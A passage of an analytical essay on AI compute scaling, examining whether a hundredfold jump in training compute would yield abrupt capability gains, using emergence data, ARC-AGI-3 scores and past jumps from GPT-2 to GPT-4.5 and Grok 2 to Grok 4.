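Reasoning also increased how many words a model could handle in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could handle at most six when answering directly, while R1, its reasoning version, handled over 100. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could complete 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 384 for Grok 4. GPT-5 used only about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, so training compute doesn't explain its lead over Grok 4.

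Adding numbers is also much simpler than real work, in which a model has many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. Good performance on this task is necessary for long projects but doesn't guarantee success. The best evidence on how compute affects performance on more realistic tasks is the comparison of Llama and Qwen models, whose time horizons grew fairly steadily with compute on logarithmic scales. Even with such steady growth, models would go from usually failing at any particular task to usually succeeding.

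### One benchmark against an index

ARC-AGI-3 seems to be a recent example of an abrupt gain. It tests whether AI can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best frontier model scored 0.5% around the test's release in March. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On trend, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by only about seven points in six months.

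The index can rise steadily even when scores on one benchmark jump, because it combines benchmarks of different difficulties. As models approach full marks on one, they start to improve on a harder one.

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% while the index gained seven points. In the model behind the index, such a benchmark must be very steep, going from 10% to 90% over about five index points. At the slope that Ho and colleagues measured within model families, a fourfold increase in compute would produce that five-point gain. If this conversion to compute is valid, a hundredfold surge would easily take a model from failure to near-perfect scores on a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3.

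But this calculation assumes that ARC-AGI-3 responds to compute as the index does, and the scores can't show that. Between March and September, developers also changed their training methods and data, and may have trained models on similar puzzles once the benchmark was public. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing a model's context. That 37-point gain required no additional training compute.

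Mathematics shows the same problem more clearly. Zhang and colleagues found that the best attainable scores on a set of hard problems kept rising over time even among models with the same pre-training compute. Someone who looked only at the dates would credit compute with gains that came from other improvements, so how fast a score rose is weak evidence of how a surge in spending would affect it. Comparing models that differ in little besides compute gives better evidence.

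### How wide the transitions are

Wei and colleagues' examples allow a rough estimate of the width. The table shows three for which they give one level of compute at which models failed and another at which models succeeded.

| Ability | Failure at | Success at | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating chance on Word in Context (PaLM) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.9 |
| Benefiting from instruction tuning | 7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 |
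| Beating chance on MMLU | 10²² FLOP | 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 to 1.7 |

These gaps partly reflect which models happened to exist. The ability could have appeared at any level of compute between two models, so the first rise above chance may be narrower than the table suggests. Mastery takes more compute than that first rise. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even at 10²⁴ FLOP, the best attainable score was 54% on their hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

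The formula for long tasks gives a similar width. In Ho and colleagues' fit, a hundredfold increase in compute corresponds to a time horizon about 17 times longer. If every step is equally reliable and longer tasks simply have more steps, a success rate of s then becomes s^(1/17). A success rate of 10% would rise to 87%, and a rate of 1% would rise to 76%. Real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the average success rate over many of them would probably change less sharply.

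A hundredfold jump in compute is therefore large enough to span the measured transitions from chance to clear success, provided they begin early enough. A transition that takes a tenfold increase fits if it begins before compute has grown tenfold. One that takes a roughly fiftyfold increase (1.7 orders of magnitude) must begin before compute has doubled. If a transition begins too late to fit, the new model would show the ability only in part.

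Such transitions may also be uncommon. Wei and colleagues deliberately collected abilities that appeared suddenly, while eight of Du and colleagues' twelve datasets showed steady improvement from the start. The largest run in the table used about 0.5% of Grok 4's training compute, so abilities that today's models lack could appear over a wider or narrower range of compute.

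## What earlier jumps in training compute delivered

Nobody has made the largest training run a hundred times larger in one step. But individual developers have made several big jumps since 2019, which show whether extra compute improved a model by about as much as expected. The table converts four of these jumps into years of trend growth, taking the trend as 5x a year. Most of the compute estimates come from Epoch AI, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

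| Jump | Compute before (FLOP) | Compute after (FLOP) | Multiplier | Time between releases | Gross years | Net years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 10²¹ | 3 × 10²³ | 100x to 300x | 15 months | 2.9 to 3.5 | +1.6 to +2.3 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 3 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 70x | 34 months | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 to 3 × 10²⁶ | 10x to 15x | 23 months | 1.4 to 1.7 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
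| Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 15x | 6 months | 1.7 | +1.2 |

A positive number in the last column means the developer's own runs grew faster than 5x a year. A developer that started from a small run may still have been behind the industry.

### GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with a million repeats of GPT-2's training, which puts GPT-2 at about 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-3 at about 300 times that. OpenAI's usual increase in training compute between whole-number generations was closer to 100 times. With either multiple, OpenAI achieved about three years of growth at the later rate in 15 months.

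But GPT-2 was far from the largest training run of its time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had used 6.7 × 10²² FLOP by December 2019. GPT-3 used about 4.5 times as much five months later, which put it only half a year ahead of a trend of 5x a year. The essayist Gwern points out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 used just twice as much compute as OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system. Measured from AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 was more than two years behind the same trend. So the surge was only in language models, which OpenAI trained with compute on a scale that developers had already used for games.

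Some of the results were predictable. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern had expected returns to start falling off by about 100 billion parameters, based on the results of other large models, but GPT-3's loss stayed on the power law that smaller models had followed.

Surprisingly, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. It did arithmetic, translated, and unscrambled anagrams this way. Gwern thought nobody could tell how flexible the model was from its scores on standard tests such as LAMBADA and WinoGrande. He suggested that a network can at first reduce its loss by memorising sums, but the internet contains too many different sums to memorise. With enough training, a general procedure for arithmetic becomes the simplest way to predict them all, and the model may switch to it quite suddenly.

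Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls a consensus in May 2020 that OpenAI had wasted a great deal of compute on moderate gains in benchmark scores. One critique was titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Opinion changed over the next six months, as people saw what the model could write. Gwern strongly supports scaling, so he isn't a neutral witness to what his opponents thought. Still, the two sides seem to have agreed that the gains on standard tests were modest, and to have disagreed about whether those tests measured what had changed. If a surge produced another such model, its developer might also need months to find out what the model could do.

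### The surge that didn't come

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), Jones predicted that within months GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook. He used "overhang" to mean a period when developers could already build a much more powerful system but hadn't realised it.

Large technology companies could easily have afforded a much larger training run than GPT-3's. Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, which he rounded to $100 billion for the three combined. A run 100 times larger than GPT-3's, at $1 billion, would have taken 1% of that. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the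 market.

Jones thought compute could also become much cheaper. The $5 million estimate assumed about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day. Prices for consumer graphics cards implied a floor of $25. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so a run a hundred times larger would have cost $364 million at $1,000 each and $9 million at $25. He doubted that anyone could get near the floor, because if they could, somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

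Chips were a tighter limit than money. He estimated that the chips for GPT-3 amounted to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so one project a hundred times larger would have needed a whole quarter's sales. He expected several such projects to exhaust the supply. He also worried that connecting hundreds of thousands of chips might require new algorithms, which could take more than a few months to validate.

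Another possible obstacle was that the scaling law's discoverers expected it to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. This turned out not to matter much, because GPT-4 was still far better than GPT-3, even though Epoch estimates that it used about 24 times that threshold.

The hundredfold projects did not appear. Lyzhov (2021) found in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the compute of the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the earlier trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, which he estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

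Nine months after his post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'". He had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he had. He still thought much larger budgets were possible, but persuading the people who controlled them had been much harder than he expected.

Gwern had given a reason for this in the discussion of Jones's post. He thought Google Brain was too focused on practical, short-term work to gamble on scale, while DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, modeled on the human brain. OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind on DeepMind's terms, so he thought it had the most to gain from betting on scale.

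In 2020, at least three companies could have afforded a hundredfold jump in training compute, but none made one. The gradualists' argument that spending comes first therefore holds only once developers agree on what compute is worth, as they largely do now.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, with about 70 times GPT-3's training compute. That was close to trend, although GPT-4 is itself one of the data points used to estimate the trend. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, was the first model that Epoch puts above 100 times GPT-3's compute. It arrived more than three years after Jones's forecast. If a company had completed a run above that hundredfold mark by the end of 2021, it would have been 1.3 years ahead of trend.

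The gains from this on-trend growth were large. The score on MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exams, rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's 50% time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. In Ho and colleagues' fit, 70 times the compute would by itself make the time horizon about 14 times as long. That is nearly three-quarters of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, and better methods would account for the rest. This split is rough because the fit comes mostly from later models, but it is fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate that scale produced about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade.

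GPT-4 also led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since then, the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 was not ahead of the compute trend, so it led for that long because its competitors were behind. Claude 3 Opus, the Anthropic model that overtook it in February 2024, used a similar amount of compute.

### GPT-4.5 and the cheaper alternative

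OpenAI released its next big scale-up, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several and change the software it had used to train GPT-4. This was similar to the networking problem that had worried Jones.

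Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the middle of those ranges gives about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 times GPT-4's compute. The low and high ends give 6 and 27 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has a much lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵, but Epoch appears to have inferred it from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so using it to test whether compute raises benchmark scores would be circular.

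Even a fifteenfold increase was less than the 22x that the trend would have produced in 23 months, so GPT-4.5 was not a surge ahead of schedule. It is still a useful test of whether a tenfold increase in training compute at the frontier brought the expected improvement.

GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126.2 for the original GPT-4, but some of that 11.4-point gain came from improvements in OpenAI's methods over the two years between them. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o is a closer comparison because it is more recent, and it scores 129.4. If GPT-4o used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the middle of Epoch's range for it, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute. Ho and colleagues found that, within model families, scores rise by about 4 points per unit of ln(compute). At that rate, ten times the compute should add about 9 points, and the actual difference was about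 8.

The blogger tmychow reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because they came out so close together, tmychow assumed they differed mainly in compute, fitted a line through their benchmark scores, and extended it to ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line. A reader objected that the training that follows pre-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on popular tests, and that outsiders can't separate its effect from that of pre-training without access to the underlying models.

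Yet GPT-4.5 was widely considered a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens, 15 times as much as GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 10 times as much. According to tmychow, OpenAI's launch video showed it performing worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model 50 times cheaper, and the company announced after a month and a half that it would retire GPT-4.5 from the service.

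On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it was already behind on the day it came out:

| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November update) | November 2024 | 129.4 |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | January 2025 | 141.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | February 2025 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 150.0 |

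Epoch AI roughly estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a ninth of GPT-4.5's.

GPT-4.5 was two points above the trend for models without reasoning training, which fits the view that its extra compute helped about as much as it should have. Ho and colleagues found that better methods alone raised the frontier by the equivalent of about 7 index points a year. Over 23 months, that plus a tenfold increase in compute should have put GPT-4.5 about 23 points above GPT-4, twice the actual gain. The shortfall could suggest that the returns to scale had fallen, but much of the progress in methods during that period came from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 didn't have. That new method seems to have offered a bigger improvement than the extra compute for much less money.

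In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in later training. Reasoning techniques would have cut the pre-training cost tenfold, to $20 million, without raising the cost of later training.

This helps explain why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, more specially made training data and more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would also have occupied a large share of OpenAI's chips. In Transformer's article, You estimated that it would take at least 200,000 of the company's roughly 500,000 chips, and probably more. He added that training a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year.

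GPT-5 nevertheless scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, less than six months later. Its time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, not far short of the 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, it had about five times as much as GPT-4, which would lengthen the time horizon by a factor of only 2.7. In that case, compute explains less than a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with nearly three-quarters of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

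A developer that had put a hundredfold budget into pre-training in early 2024 would have missed this change of method. On the slope above, its model would have gained about 18 points over GPT-4o and reached 147 or 148, a level that o3 and Grok 4 reached by mid-2025. Its lead would have lasted perhaps a year, at enormous expense, unless it then added reasoning training to the larger model. Epoch expected the shift away from large pre-training runs to be temporary, because developers were quickly increasing the compute for reasoning training and it would soon rival the compute for the rest of the run. OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training project, which fits that expectation.

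### xAI's rapid build-up

Epoch AI estimates that xAI, a newcomer, used 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Grok 2 and about 15 times as much, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to train Grok 3, which it released six months later, in February 2025. *Compute-intensive models*, part of Epoch's database, bases the Grok 3 estimate on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

This was a jump of 1.7 gross years in half a year for xAI, but hardly a jump for the industry, because growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 would also have led to a run of about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. xAI's spending had taken it from well below that trend to almost exactly on it.

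Capability rose slightly less than the increase in compute would suggest. At 4 points per unit of ln(compute), a fifteenfold increase should add about 11 index points, but Grok 3 scored 8 points higher than the December 2024 version of Grok 2. Uncertainty in the scores could explain the difference. Grok 3 scored 139.1, which was behind o1 and level with GPT-4.5 within the margin of error.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, less than two years after launching, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025). Some of its results were well ahead of the competition. It scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, against 26.9% for the next best model. It also got every question right on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, which TBPN Digest took as a sign that the questions had leaked into its training data.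 A month later, GPT-5 failed to beat it on the ARC-AGI puzzles and was about level with it on GPQA, as Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, noted.

Over a wider range of tests, Grok 4 reached the frontier but did not pass it. Its index score of 146.9 was about the same as that of OpenAI's o3, released in April, and two points below the trend for reasoning models at the time. GPT-5 then scored three points higher than Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute. If the two companies' methods had been equally good, Grok 4's extra compute should have put it about six points ahead of GPT-5. It therefore fell about nine points short, which is equivalent to about eight months of progress at the frontier.

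Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". That description is a little unfair to Grok 4, since xAI reportedly used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, which no other company was known to have done. But a new project with plenty of money and weaker methods could easily lose several months of its expected lead in the same way. A government would avoid some of this loss by taking over an existing laboratory instead of founding one.

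### Few cases, and none of them clean

Four jumps is a very small sample, and three of them come from one company. Only GPT-3 was clearly early, and only among language models. Its training run used less than a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4's. Epoch's current index doesn't go back far enough to include GPT-3, so the largest surge on the list has the poorest measurements of what it achieved.

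The compute estimates for the later models are too rough for fine comparisons. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at 246 million H100-hours, but says the public statements behind this figure are often vague. Its estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are also hard to reconcile. If xAI kept Grok 3's pre-training and added an equal amount of reinforcement learning compute, Grok 4 should have used close to twice as much compute as Grok 3, but Epoch's totals differ by less than 10%. A factor-of-two error in compute corresponds to almost three index points, about the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.

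Methods also changed in every case, so no jump isolates the effect of compute. Developers usually choose to scale up after smaller experiments have gone well, and they tend to release the models that turn out best. Epoch mentions Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a large model that did not clearly beat its rivals, and there may be other disappointing runs that outsiders don't know about. A government surge would start on a political timetable, whether or not the latest methods were ready for a much larger run.
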